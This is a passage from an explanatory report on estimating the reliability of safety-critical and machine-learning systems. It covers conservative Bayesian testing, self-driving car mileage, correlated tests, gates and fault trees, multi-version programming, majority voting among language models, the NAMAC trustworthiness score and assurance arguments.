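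No amount of testing can support a limit below e, because the assessor has given no reason to think that the system is any better than that. When q is 90%, the method also needs more tests than the classical one for any limit less than about a third above e. The assessor must also avoid counting evidence twice, so any simulated patients used to justify the 90% can't be among the 830 tests.

The worst prior also depends on the question. Suppose the hospital wants to know the expected pfd after 100 successes, so that it can predict the number of wrong prescriptions. The two-point prior above, with q at 90%, gives about 0.00018. But a prior that puts the 10% of doubt at a pfd of about 0.01 gives about 0.0005, which means five wrong prescriptions in 10,000 instead of two. Zhao and colleagues warned in 2020 that using the worst case for one measure to calculate another always gives an optimistic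 result.

### How many miles a self-driving car needs

The best-known application is to self-driving cars. In 2013, American drivers had 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. A widely cited study by the RAND Corporation used the classical method to work out how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for a developer whose goal was a car 100 times as safe as a human driver:

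| Method | Miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| Classical (RAND) | 275 million |
| 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal | 69 million |
| 10% prior confidence | 476 million |

The 90% is illustrative and doesn't come from an assessment of an actual car. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a developer might justify it with a simple safety monitor that contains no machine learning, because engineers can verify it by conventional methods. They also consider vehicles with less demanding requirements, such as those that inspect offshore rigs. For these, with 90% prior confidence and the same e and p as the antibiotic adviser, fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles would be enough.

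After one fatality in the test, the worst-case calculation assumes that the good system would be extremely safe. Such a system would be very unlikely to have had a fatal accident, so the accident is strong evidence that the car is not the good system. The calculation therefore needs a lower limit on the fatality rate that anyone could achieve. Zhao and colleagues set it at one fatality in 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or an engine can always fail. To claim a rate of 4.12 fatalities per billion miles after one fatality, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.88 billion test miles, compared with 1.15 billion for an assessor who started by treating all rates as equally likely.

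The floor is also a judgement, and raising it to one in 10¹² would cut the 3.88 billion miles to about 2.2 billion.

### Credit for an earlier version

A developer who updates the car's software would like to keep the credit for the miles already driven. Zhao and colleagues worked out in 2020 how much credit is justified. Version A has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, just enough for the claim that it is as safe as a human driver. The developer replaces it with version B, and the assessor states a confidence that B is at least as safe as A. To make the same claim for B with 95% confidence, the developer needs these further miles:

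| Confidence that B is at least as safe as A | Further miles without a fatality |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The last row requires more than the 69 million miles A needed from the start because the assessor had 90% confidence that A met the developer's goal but has no such direct confidence in B. If a design review of B independently justified 90% confidence, the assessor could start again with B and require 69 million miles.

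The same formula applies to the antibiotic adviser. If the old version passed 830 tests and the assessor is 99% confident that retraining did not make it worse, the new version needs about 240 new cases. At 80% confidence, it needs about 2,190. Retraining can introduce errors while correcting others, so 99% confidence would be hard to justify without comparing the two versions on the same cases.

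A record of steady improvement is not enough to justify it either. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues fitted reliability growth models to the 528 times Waymo's test cars left autonomous mode over 51 months. After correcting the models for their past errors, they estimated a median of 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next event. They considered this useful for planning tests but not for safety claims, because the latest update could break the trend and the models would not reflect the change until the next failure.

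The method also works when an unchanged system moves to a new place, such as a second city or hospital. The assessor then states how confident they are that the new conditions are no harder than the old ones.

### When one test result affects the next

All these calculations assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, drop this assumption by adding a second unknown, λ, the chance that the system fails again immediately after a failure. If λ equals the pfd, the tests are independent. If λ is higher, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. A system with pfd x then passes n tests with probability

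(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹.

A system with a pfd of 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 tests if its results are independent, and a 74% chance if λ is 0.9. If λ is 1, the system repeats its first result forever, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing any number of tests, and only the first test is informative.

An assessor rarely knows λ, but can state a degree of belief that the results are positively correlated. In a second paper, Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, combine this belief with the simple statement about q and e. When every test succeeds, the worst case assigns the whole of the belief, which we can call c, to a system that just misses the limit and repeats its first result for ever. Leaving aside negative correlation, which makes little difference here, the confidence becomes

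q(1 − e)ⁿ / [q(1 − e)ⁿ + c(1 − p) + (1 − q − c)(1 − p)ⁿ].

For the antibiotic adviser, with q at 90%, even a 1% belief in correlation has a large effect:

| Tests without failure | Confidence if the tests are certainly independent | Confidence with a 1% belief in positive correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 830 | 95.0% | 94.4% |
| 2,995 | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 97.1% |
| 50,000 | over 99.9% | 38% |

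More successes can lower confidence because the good system in the worst case has a pfd of 0.0001, so it should have failed about five times in 50,000 tests. After that many tests without a failure, the system that repeats its first result becomes the more likely explanation. In one of Salako and Zhao's examples, 100,000 successes support a pfd below 0.000047 with 99% confidence if the tests are independent. With a 0.35% belief in positive correlation, they support only a pfd below 0.1, a bound about 2,000 times as high.

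The confidence would not fall if the assessor could state that the system may have no faults. With 90% confidence in a fault-free adviser and the same 1% belief in correlation, the confidence would rise towards a maximum of 98.9%. Salako and Zhao consider such a statement plausible for the simple software that shuts down a reactor, but not for a self-driving car that relies on machine learning. The statement would be just as hard to defend for an antibiotic adviser.

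Oddly, an isolated failure among successes can help, because it rules out a system that repeats its first result forever. Confidence can then approach 100%, although only after far more tests. But if the assessor's belief in positive correlation is as large as q, isolated failures reduce the worst-case confidence to zero, and further successes never restore it.

It is more practical to look for the cause of the correlation. Salako and Zhao mention test generators that happen to produce only easy cases and oracles that miss failures. After a few thousand successes, a hospital would probably learn more from checking the generator and the reviewers than from running another 10,000 cases.

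### Logs that leave out the type of failure

Even a cautious calculation can give an optimistic answer if the records lack detail. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (August 2026), Salako and Muhammad study a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and either allows them or intervenes. The monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but many logs record only that it failed. The type of failure can matter even though the assessor wants to limit the total failure rate, in which both types count equally.

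In their example, the assessor has 90% prior confidence that the monitor fails at most 1.09 times in ten billion decisions, and assumes that neither type of failure is rarer than one in 10¹⁵. The monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions, which supports a certain limit on its failure rate with 95% confidence, and then fails once. To regain 95% confidence in that limit, an assessor who knows the type of failure needs about ten trillion more correct decisions. An assessor who doesn't know the type would calculate that about a thousandth as many are enough. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each making ten decisions a second without stopping, would take about three years to make the larger number of decisions and about 28 hours to make the smaller.

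Suppose the monitor's single failure was a missed danger. If nearly all the errors of a monitor that meets the goal would be false alarms, a missed danger is strong evidence against the claim. An assessor can't account for this if the log records only a "failure". The calculation still gives the worst case for the information that went into it, but the worst case could be more severe if the type of failure were known.

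If the assessor sets a floor only for the total failure rate and not for each failure type, one failure of known type reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no further testing can restore it. But if the monitor never fails, the two kinds of log give identical results because there is no failure type to record.

The figures are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that successive decisions in a moving car are not really independent. The size of the gap also depends on the floor, but raising the floor a thousandfold would still leave nearly six trillion decisions to make. If there is no longer a record of which type each failure was, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible division of the failures between the types and using the lowest. It would be better to record the type when the failure happens, along with enough data to work out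 later whether an intervention was necessary.

### A range of priors for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* presents HIP-LLM, a method that starts from many priors and reports the range of answers they produce, whereas conservative Bayesian inference reports only the worst. HIP-LLM estimates success rates for narrow types of task, such as basic Python exercises, for the domains that group them, such as coding, and for the whole model. Results on one type of task inform the estimates for others in the same domain, but not in other domains. A domain's success rate is an average of the rates for its task types, and the model's is an average of the domain rates, both weighted by the operational profile.

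The prior for each domain has four parameters, a, b, c and d. The expected success rate is a / (a + b), and it has the weight of c / d earlier observations on average. In the experiments, a and b ranged from 1 to 12, and c and d from 1 to 25. Expected success rates therefore ranged from 8% to 92%, with the weight of at most 25 earlier observations on average.

The researchers tested four models from 2024 and 2025 on two sets of programming tasks and two of reading questions. The expected chance of success on the next task ranged from 80% to 87%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the highest. Even at 87% per task, a model has only about a 25% chance of getting ten in a row right.

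In a simulation with a known success rate of 58.6%, the researchers generated between 100 and 1,000 results for each of four types of task. HIP-LLM's 90% range ran from 54.5% to 61.0%. An ordinary Bayesian model with a single flat prior gave 54.9% to 60.6%, so the wide choice of priors made little difference. This is because failures were common, and the data outweighed the priors. In a test with no failures, the prior matters far more. (In a larger simulation, some of HIP-LLM's median estimates lie outside its own 90% ranges, which must be an error, so the smaller simulation is the better guide.)

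The weights matter more than the priors here. The researchers had no data on actual use, so as a stand-in they set the weights in proportion to the size of each benchmark, which made reading questions 85% of the total. They expect assessors to supply a real operational profile. When they used dataset sizes in the simulation instead of the true weights, the 90% range narrowed to between 55.3% and 59.4%. It still contained the right answer, but a user could have mistaken the narrower range for a more reliable one. HIP-LLM also assumes that every task starts in a new session, so it does not suit agents that carry information from one task to the next.

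Translating beliefs into ranges of parameters can produce values the assessor never meant to include. The paper expresses a belief in a success rate of 80% to 90% by letting a run from 8 to 18 and b from 2 to 4. These ranges also allow a to be 8 and b to be 4, which gives an expected rate of 67%.

### Where the prior confidence comes from

The obvious objection to conservative Bayesian inference is that q, the assessor's starting confidence, is a judgement. The assessor cannot derive the 90% from the test results, yet the answer depends heavily on it. At 95%, the adviser would need no tests. The objection is strongest for neural networks, because engineers have little experience of how often a favourable review of one turns out to be right.

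Zhao and colleagues (2020) propose basing q on history. The assessor would look at similar systems that passed similar checks and find what fraction proved, after long use, to have met their goals. If 18 out of 20 did, the fraction would be 90%, but with so few systems the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A cautious assessor who used 68% would need about 2,430 tests instead of 830, which is not much better than the classical 2,995.

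Where no such history exists, Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods for drawing out expert judgement. Experts might say how much each of several possible sequences of successes and failures would surprise them. NUREG-1150, a large American study of nuclear risks, used formal methods to obtain probabilities where data were lacking. Salako and Muhammad also advise repeating the calculation with every value of q that someone could reasonably defend.

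The main defence of the method is that q is explicit, so other people can challenge it. A regulator who thinks 80% is more realistic than 90% can see from the table that the lower value requires 901 more tests, and can ask for them. With the beta curve, the regulator would have to notice an assumption hidden in the curve's shape. This defence seems sound as long as the assessor fixes q before the tests begin. Otherwise, a developer who has run only 500 tests could reach 95% confidence by setting q to 92.4% afterwards.

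## Judging the whole system from its parts

The tests and priors described so far treat the system as a single unit, but an assessor often has separate data on its parts, such as the model's error rate, the share of errors that the gate catches and audit results for the pharmacists. Combining them is simple arithmetic, but the result can be far too optimistic because parts that look separate may fail together.

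### How many errors get past a gate

Suppose that the antibiotic adviser's model is wrong on 4% of prescriptions, and that its gate holds 90% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones. With e for the model's error rate, d for the share of wrong outputs held and f for the share of right outputs held,

residual failure rate = e(1 − d) / [e(1 − d) + (1 − e)(1 − f)].

The hospital then starts to treat a new group of patients. The model's error rate rises to 10%, and the gate now catches only half of the errors. These are the results for 10,000 prescriptions:

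| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 400 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that pass | 40 | 500 |
| Right recommendations that pass | 8,640 | 8,100 |
| Pass rate | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| Residual failure rate | 0.46% | 5.8% |

The residual failure rate is more than 12 times as high. The worse model alone would have raised it to 1.2%, and the worse gate alone to 2.3%. The model and the gate are likely to get worse together, because patients unlike those in the training data are hard for both. The pass rate hardly changes, so a hospital that watched only that rate would not notice the increase in failures.

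Even before the change, the hospital would struggle to prove that the system is good enough. To show with 95% confidence that the residual failure rate is below 0.5%, it would need 598 passed cases without a failure, which would take about 689 prescriptions in all. A system with a true rate of 0.46% would get through that many cases without a failure only about 6% of the time. The true rate would have to be about 0.12% for the system to have an even chance.

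### Idaho National Laboratory's gate for a reactor model

A gate therefore needs its own tests, on the kinds of input that might defeat it. Shorthill, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrated Framework for Risk Assessment of Safety-related Digital Instrumentation and Control*, describe such a test at Idaho National Laboratory. Their gate, called DARE, checks a version of NAMAC's diagnosis network that infers the fuel temperature from the flow of sodium and its temperature above the core. It works in four steps:

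1. DARE takes the two inputs together with the fuel temperature that the network has inferred from them.
2. It finds the nearest examples in the training data, three in this test, and scores how close each one is. An identical example scores 1, and the score falls towards zero with distance.
3. It averages the scores and multiplies the average by the network's success rate in training. The researchers call the result the instantaneous success rate.
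4. It passes the prediction if this figure is at least 0.5.

DARE can catch some errors on familiar inputs because it includes the network's answer in the comparison. For example, a sodium temperature of 520°C with a flow of 350 kg per second is well within the training data. If the network then predicted a fuel temperature of 690°C, DARE would hold back that answer because no training example near those readings has that fuel temperature.

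The researchers trained the network on 125 simulated accidents and counted a prediction as right if it was within 10°C of the simulated temperature:

| Test | Right, passed | Right, held | Wrong, passed | Wrong, held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 accidents similar to the training data | 383,643 | 46,227 | 0 | 80,130 |
| 255 accidents with cooler fuel | 209,976 | 178,829 | 0 | 121,195 |
| One accident with a drifting temperature sensor | 315 | 376 | 0 | 1,310 |

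No wrong prediction passed, but DARE also held back 11% of the right predictions in the similar accidents, 46% in the cooler ones and 54% when the sensor drifted. The evidence is weaker than a million predictions would suggest, because the predictions within one accident are closely related. If each of the 510 accidents in the first two rows counts as one test, the 95% upper bound on the share of such accidents with a false pass is about 0.6%.

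The perfect record also depended on how far an input could be from a training example before DARE held back the network's prediction. The researchers had picked these distances arbitrarily for this test. When they tuned the distances on the training data to block every wrong prediction and hold back few right ones, some wrong predictions passed in the new accidents. Shorthill and colleagues therefore advise using shorter distances than the tuned ones.

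Despite its name, the instantaneous success rate is not a probability of success. In the cooler accidents, every prediction that DARE held had a figure below 0.5, but about 60% were right. The researchers also tried to derive the network's reliability over many demands from this figure. They rejected their first formula, which made reliability fall with use, because software does not wear out. They settled on multiplying the success rate in training by the average closeness score, but acknowledge that this may be incomplete. An assessor would do better to use the counts in the table, which at least record successes and failures.

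### Fault trees and common causes

DARE evaluates the network using the network's training data, so an error in the simulator that produced those data would affect both the network and DARE's evaluation of it. Engineers use fault trees to look for such shared sources of error.

A fault tree starts from an unwanted event and works back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Events joined by AND must all happen, while any one of the events joined by OR is enough. For the antibiotic adviser before the change in patients, a wrong prescription reaches the patient through any of three branches:

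| Branch | Calculation | Share of prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| The model is wrong AND the gate passes its answer | 0.04 × 0.1 | 0.40% |
| The gate holds the case AND the pharmacist chooses wrongly | 0.132 × 0.02 | 0.26% |
| The screen shows a different drug from the one that passed | Assumed | 0.01% |
| Total | | 0.67% |

If the held cases are harder than average and the pharmacist errs on 8% of them instead of 2%, the total error rate rises to about 1.5%. The pharmacist would then make more than twice as many errors as the gate lets through.

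Multiplying probabilities along a branch is correct only if each later probability is conditional on the earlier events, so the gate's 0.1 has to be its miss rate on the model's own errors. Suppose engineers measured it on scrambled records instead, which are easy to recognize as strange. The gate might catch 90% of those but far fewer of the model's real mistakes, and the 0.40% would be wrong even though both measurements were accurate.

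A common-cause failure occurs when one cause makes several components fail on the same demand. Suppose a tenth of the model's errors come from plausible mistakes in the patient's record, such as a weight in pounds entered as kilograms. The gate checks the same record, where nothing looks unusual, so it passes all of these errors. It still catches 90% of the others. Of 10,000 prescriptions, 76 wrong ones now pass instead of 40, and the residual failure rate is 0.87% instead of 0.46%. Even if a better gate of the same kind caught every other error, the rate would be 0.46%, because the shared errors would still pass.

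Shorthill and colleagues group components that share an input, a software design or a functional requirement. They grade seven defences, such as testing and differences between inputs, to estimate what share of each group's failures would be common to all its members. That share is 76% if every grade is the weakest and under 0.1% if every grade is the strongest. If only the grade for inputs is the weakest, the share is still 24%. For the adviser, a 24% share would give a residual failure rate of about 1.4%. The researchers devised the scheme for conventional control systems and the grades depend on judgement, so this figure is only a rough indication of the risk of feeding the model and the gate from one record.

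Using different suppliers does not fully protect against programs making the same errors either. Shorthill and colleagues cite a 1990 case in which four mathematics programs, from different companies and in different programming languages, all gave the same incorrect results.

Errors also spread from one component to the next. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* distinguishes primary errors, which a component makes on good input, from propagated errors, which result from bad input. In a self-driving car, a blurred camera image may cause the detection software to miss a vehicle, which then makes the car's map of its surroundings wrong too. The error records do not label errors as primary or propagated, and bad input makes a later error more likely but not certain.

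This matters for any component that engineers test on its own. Suppose NAMAC's diagnosis is wrong in 2% of cases, and its forecasting network is wrong 1% of the time when the diagnosis is right and 60% of the time when the diagnosis is wrong. A test that used only correct diagnoses would show a 1% error rate for the forecasts, but the rate in the assembled system would be about 2.2%.

### Why separately written programs fail together

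One apparent solution is to build several versions of a program independently and take a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three versions fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two of them will fail together about three times in a trillion. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a program that runs once a second, independent failures would make the chance of a system failure in an hour about one in 100 million. If nothing is known about how the failures are related, that chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1%.

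Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

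Of the 27 versions, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. But in some test cases, eight versions failed at once. At the average failure rate of 0.0007 that Butler and Finelli report, versions that failed independently would have less than a one in a trillion chance of producing at least one such case in a million tests. The results ruled out independence at the 99% confidence level, and Butler and Finelli note that later experiments by other researchers agreed.

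Supporters of multi-version programming criticized the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements. Most of the programmers had only a few months' work experience, which is an obvious reservation, but the joint failures probably came from parts of the problem that were hard regardless of experience. When the researchers asked the students which parts were hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

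Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain the effect by the varying difficulty of demands. If one version fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other version is more likely to fail too. For two versions that different teams produce in the same way, theory gives

chance that both fail = (average pfd)² + variance of difficulty,

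where the difficulty of a demand is the chance that a version written in this way fails on it. Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that a version has a 10% chance of failing on each of those, and that it never fails on the rest. The average pfd is 0.001, so multiplication suggests that both versions fail on one demand in a million. The correct figure is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as high.

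A second version is still worth having in this example, because the pair fails only a tenth as often as one version alone. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the experiments showed considerable benefits on average, and that Airbus flight control systems with diverse software have a long record with apparently no critical failures. It is hard to find out how much a particular system has gained. Butler and Finelli describe a system of three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, with joint failures once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an assessor who then assumed independence would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

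The cost of writing several versions used to limit the method mainly to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. The lower cost doesn't make the versions' failures any more independent, and if one language model writes them all, they may well share more mistakes than the students' programs did.

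### A second channel that may have no faults

Littlewood and Rushby offer a legitimate way to multiply two probabilities. Their example is Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station with two protection systems, or channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to plausibly claim it had no faults, and its probability of failure on demand (pfd) was required to be no worse than 0.001. The secondary channel does much less and does not depend on software, so its design might be perfect, meaning that it will never cause a critical failure.

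Let pA be the pfd of the complex channel A, and let pB be the probability that the simple channel B is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance that both fail is no higher than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. For someone who already knows pA, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on a randomly chosen demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

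This gives

system pfd ≤ pA × pB.

The third step works with B's imperfection because a fault in B's design is present on every demand. It would not work with B's failures, since a failure of B is evidence that the demand is hard. If pA is 0.001 and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the system fails on at most one demand in 100,000. This bound is cautious because it is calculated as if an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

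In practice the assessor knows neither pA nor pB for certain, and doubts about the two may be linked. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the shared requirements are sound. If they are, pA is 0.0001 and pB is 0.001; if they are poor, pA is 0.01 and pB is 0.1. Multiplying the average pA by the average pB gives about 0.000012, but the average of the products is about 0.0001, more than eight times as high. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, extends the method to a second channel that is only "quasi-perfect", but links between the assessor's beliefs about pA and pB remain a difficulty.

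In *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, Burns and Littlewood argue that doubts about the two channels can be separate when the only question is whether a program meets its deadlines. Engineers measure channel A's timing and analyse channel B's mathematically, so the evidence for the two has little in common. Burns and Littlewood consider a pB below 0.001 reasonable for a simple channel with good tools and tests.

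Their own examples show why nobody should set pB to zero. In 1994, researchers published a proof that a method for checking message timing in cars was correct. Manufacturers used it for the systems in at least 20 million cars before someone found a flaw in 2007. Other threats to a claim of perfection include an incorrect hardware manual, a bug in the analysis tool and an engineer who uses the tool wrongly. (In the case of the cars, Burns and Littlewood report that the flaw would not have caused missed deadlines.)

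For the reactor adviser, channel B might be a fixed rule that shuts the reactor down when the sodium passes a certain temperature. If the adviser's pfd is 1% and there is a 10% chance that the rule is flawed, the chance that both fail in an accident is at most 0.1%. That is half the target of 0.2%, which neither part comes close to meeting alone. A second neural network could not replace the rule, because nobody could plausibly claim that it was perfect. NAMAC's discrepancy checker could not replace it either while it relies on a network to infer the fuel temperature.

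The rule must also cover the same failures as the adviser. A perfect table of maximum doses would still not catch an antibiotic that is wrong at any dose. A system in which either channel can shut the reactor down will also have more unnecessary shutdowns, which Littlewood and Rushby analyse separately.

### Majority voting among three language models

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) tested voting on a task with official answers in *More Agents, More Reliable?*. The European Chemicals Agency lists hazard statements for chemical substances, such as a warning that a liquid is flammable. Three models each read saved images of the agency's pages and reported the statements. The vote kept each statement that a majority of the models reported. An answer was right only if its whole set of statements matched the agency's record.

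The researchers chose nine substances, two with a single hazard statement and seven with several. They gave each substance to every model ten times. Three of the 270 calls failed for technical reasons, which left 267. The researchers assumed that substances with several statements make up 80% of actual use.

Each failure rate was estimated with HIP-LLM, which starts from many priors. The resulting "envelope" is the range of estimates those priors give. It is not a confidence interval and does not include the uncertainty from a small sample.

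| System | Failures, one statement | Failures, several statements | Envelope for the pfd |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 20 | 0 of 70 | 0.05% to 3.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0 of 18 | 7 of 69 | 8.2% to 12.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 of 20 | 30 of 70 | 33.9% to 37.7% |
| Vote, calculated from the three models | | | 3.6% to 6.2% |
| Vote, estimated from its own results | 0 of 20 | 1 of 70 | 1.2% to 5.0% |

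Voting was much better than using the worst model but did not clearly beat the best one. A perfect model can still be outvoted if the other two make the same mistake. On substances with several statements, Gemini failed about 10% of the time and Qwen about 43%, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on about 4.3% of demands. The calculation cautiously assumes that they outvote GPT-5-mini whenever both fail, because two models that omit different statements would each be outvoted on their own mistake.

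The program that counts the votes can also fail. Tunctürk and colleagues set its failure rate at 0.1% for the table. At 5%, the calculated envelope would be 8.3% to 10.8%, and the vote would be little better than Gemini alone. The vote's one real failure followed a server error that removed Gemini's answer. The two remaining models then had to agree, but one of them had left out a statement. The calculation did not include this two-model fallback.

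The researchers also allowed for shared causes of failure, but this raised the upper end of the calculated envelope only from 6.2% to 7.2%, even at the most extreme setting. Their formula limits shared failures to those of the best model, which had none in the test. It therefore leaves out causes that affect only the two weaker models. If all of Gemini's errors coincided with Qwen's and omitted the same statements, the vote would fail on about 10% of the substances with several statements. All three models also read the same saved page, so voting could not have corrected the error if an earlier step had fetched the wrong page.

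The small number of substances is a more serious limitation. All seven of Gemini's failures were on one substance and all 30 of Qwen's were on three, so the ten runs on a substance were far from independent. Tunctürk and colleagues put the effective sample size somewhere between 9 and 267. They repeated the analysis with each substance counted once, as a failure if most of its runs failed:

| System | Envelope with 267 runs | Envelope with nine substances |
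|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.05% to 3.6% | 0.4% to 33.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8.2% to 12.6% | 11.9% to 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 33.9% to 37.7% | 32.7% to 56.4% |
| Vote, calculated | 3.6% to 6.2% | 4.8% to 40.7% |
| Vote, from its own results | 1.2% to 5.0% | 0.4% to 32.2% |

The wider envelopes overlap so much that the study can't show whether the vote or GPT-5-mini is more reliable. It also can't show that the models' errors are independent. Gemini failed on one of the seven substances and Qwen failed on three others, but failures in those numbers would fall on different substances by chance 57% of the time.

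The study's most useful advice is to compare a vote with the best single model, since a developer who decided against voting would use that model. For this task, the developer could also have used the money spent on running the other two models to test GPT-5-mini on more substances.

### How NAMAC's 70% trustworthiness score is built

Wang and colleagues took a different approach to the assembled NAMAC system in 2024. They rated the work that had gone into it and combined the ratings into one score. A rating of High counts as 100%, Medium as 70%, Low as 20% and no evidence as zero. The researchers chose these values themselves, along with the weights:

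| Area | Weight | Ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 40% | Geometry of the simulated reactor: Medium. Physics: Medium. Comparison with experiments: Low. Simulator's uncertainty: Low | 45% |
| Training of the networks | 30% | Choice of inputs and methods: Medium. Tuning: High | 85% |
| Assessment of the networks | 20% | Uncertainty of each network: Low. Risk of the assembled system: Low | 20% |
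| Requirements | 10% | Assumed perfect | 100% |

The score for the diagnosis and forecasting models is therefore

0.4 × 45 + 0.3 × 85 + 0.2 × 20 + 0.1 × 100 = 57.5%.

The total also includes NAMAC's structure (how its parts fit together), which the researchers assumed to be perfect. A weight of about 30% for the structure gives the published total, since 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 57.5 is about 70%.

More than half of that total comes from assumptions, with 30 points from the structure and seven from the requirements. Ratings of actual evidence contribute only about 33. Wang and colleagues note that nobody had explicitly applied requirements engineering, the systematic checking of requirements, to NAMAC. If they had rated that as "no evidence", the total would have been about 63%.

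The ratings behind NAMAC's score describe how thoroughly people did the work. They don't include any count of right and wrong recommendations, so the score doesn't mean that NAMAC gives correct advice 70% of the time. The score would be the same at a plant with gradual pump accidents and at one with abrupt accidents, although the failure rates could be very different.

Averaging also lets high ratings in one area make up for low ratings in another. If all four ratings for the training data fell to zero, the total would still be about 58%, but networks trained on worthless data would give advice that was worthless too. One of the low ratings reflects a serious gap, because nobody had compared the simulator's peak fuel temperature, the quantity NAMAC exists to keep under its limit, with an experimental measurement.

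The result depends heavily on how the ratings are combined. If the eight rated items were independent conditions that all had to hold, and the percentages were their probabilities, the chance of meeting all eight would be 0.7³ × 0.2⁴ × 1, or about 0.05%. This is no better than 70% as an estimate of how often the advice is right, but it shows that the 70% comes largely from averaging the ratings.

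Wang and colleagues do multiply to get their other score, the 79% confidence during operation, where every condition has to hold. The two scores measure different things and are calculated differently, so the rise from 70% to 79% isn't evidence that NAMAC becomes more trustworthy once it is running. Both scores assume that the advice arrives on time, and they leave out errors in the list of actions and in the ranking step.

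The researchers say that the method shows decision makers the judgements in an assessment and where the uncertainty and subjectivity lie, and that it helps developers set priorities. They do not present the 70% as a failure rate. The method serves these purposes reasonably well. Raising the rating of either the comparison with experiments or the analysis of the assembled system's risk from Low to High would add about 5.6 points. The choice of inputs and methods has a larger weight, but it is already rated Medium, so raising it to High would add only about three points.

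### Assurance arguments

An assurance argument, or assurance case, connects the same kinds of evidence without averaging them. It divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims that together would justify it, and attaches evidence to each. Dong and colleagues use this structure for systems that contain machine learning. They derive the claims by studying hazards and using fault trees to divide a safety target among the components. For an image classifier, the claim is a limit on the chance of misclassifying a random input. The evidence covers how often each kind of input occurs and how easily small changes to such inputs cause a misclassification.

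Suppose the hospital wants to claim that at most 1% of prescriptions are wrong when the adviser is in use. The argument might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.5% of passed recommendations are wrong | 598 passed cases from this hospital without a failure | A new group of patients, or reviewers who miss errors |
| Pharmacists get at most 2% of held cases wrong | An audit of held cases | An audit of ordinary cases instead |
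| The screen shows the recommendation that passed | Tests of the display program | An update to that program |
| Mistakes in patients' records do not defeat both the model and the gate | A check against earlier records | Earlier records with the same mistake |

With a pass rate of 86.8%, the first two limits allow about 0.7% of prescriptions to be wrong, which leaves some room for errors from the display. But if the audit finds that pharmacists err on 8% of held cases, the total could reach 1.5% and the hospital can no longer make its claim, even with perfect evidence for the display program. If the hospital had averaged the four claims with equal weight on NAMAC's scale, the score would still have been 80% after the pharmacists' rating fell from High to Low.

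The same structure would have exposed the gap in NAMAC's evidence. No measurement would support the claim "The simulator predicts peak fuel temperature correctly", and every claim that depended on it would be unsupported until someone found a way to test the simulator's prediction.

An assurance argument can still be wrong, most easily because someone left out a claim. Without the last row of the table, the hospital's argument would look complete, and nobody would be asked for evidence about shared records. Dong and colleagues accept that there is not yet a definitive way to derive safety requirements for machine learning or divide them among components. A reviewer should therefore look for missing claims as well as weak evidence. One way to find missing claims is to have someone outside the development team draw a fault tree.

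## Releasing the system in stages and watching it in use

An assurance argument made before release relies on tests, and real cases may differ from the tested ones. Staged release limits the harm if they do. The system first handles a few cases under close supervision, and its owners extend its use only while the results stay good.

If the antibiotic adviser were wrong on 5% of prescriptions and a hospital followed it for everyone from the first day, about 500 of the year's 10,000 prescriptions would be wrong. If doctors instead checked the first 100 before they reached patients, there would be a 99.4% chance of at least one error among them, and the hospital could stop there. Rarer errors are harder to catch this way. With a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance of an error in the first 100 prescriptions would be less than 10%.

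### How large the next stage can be

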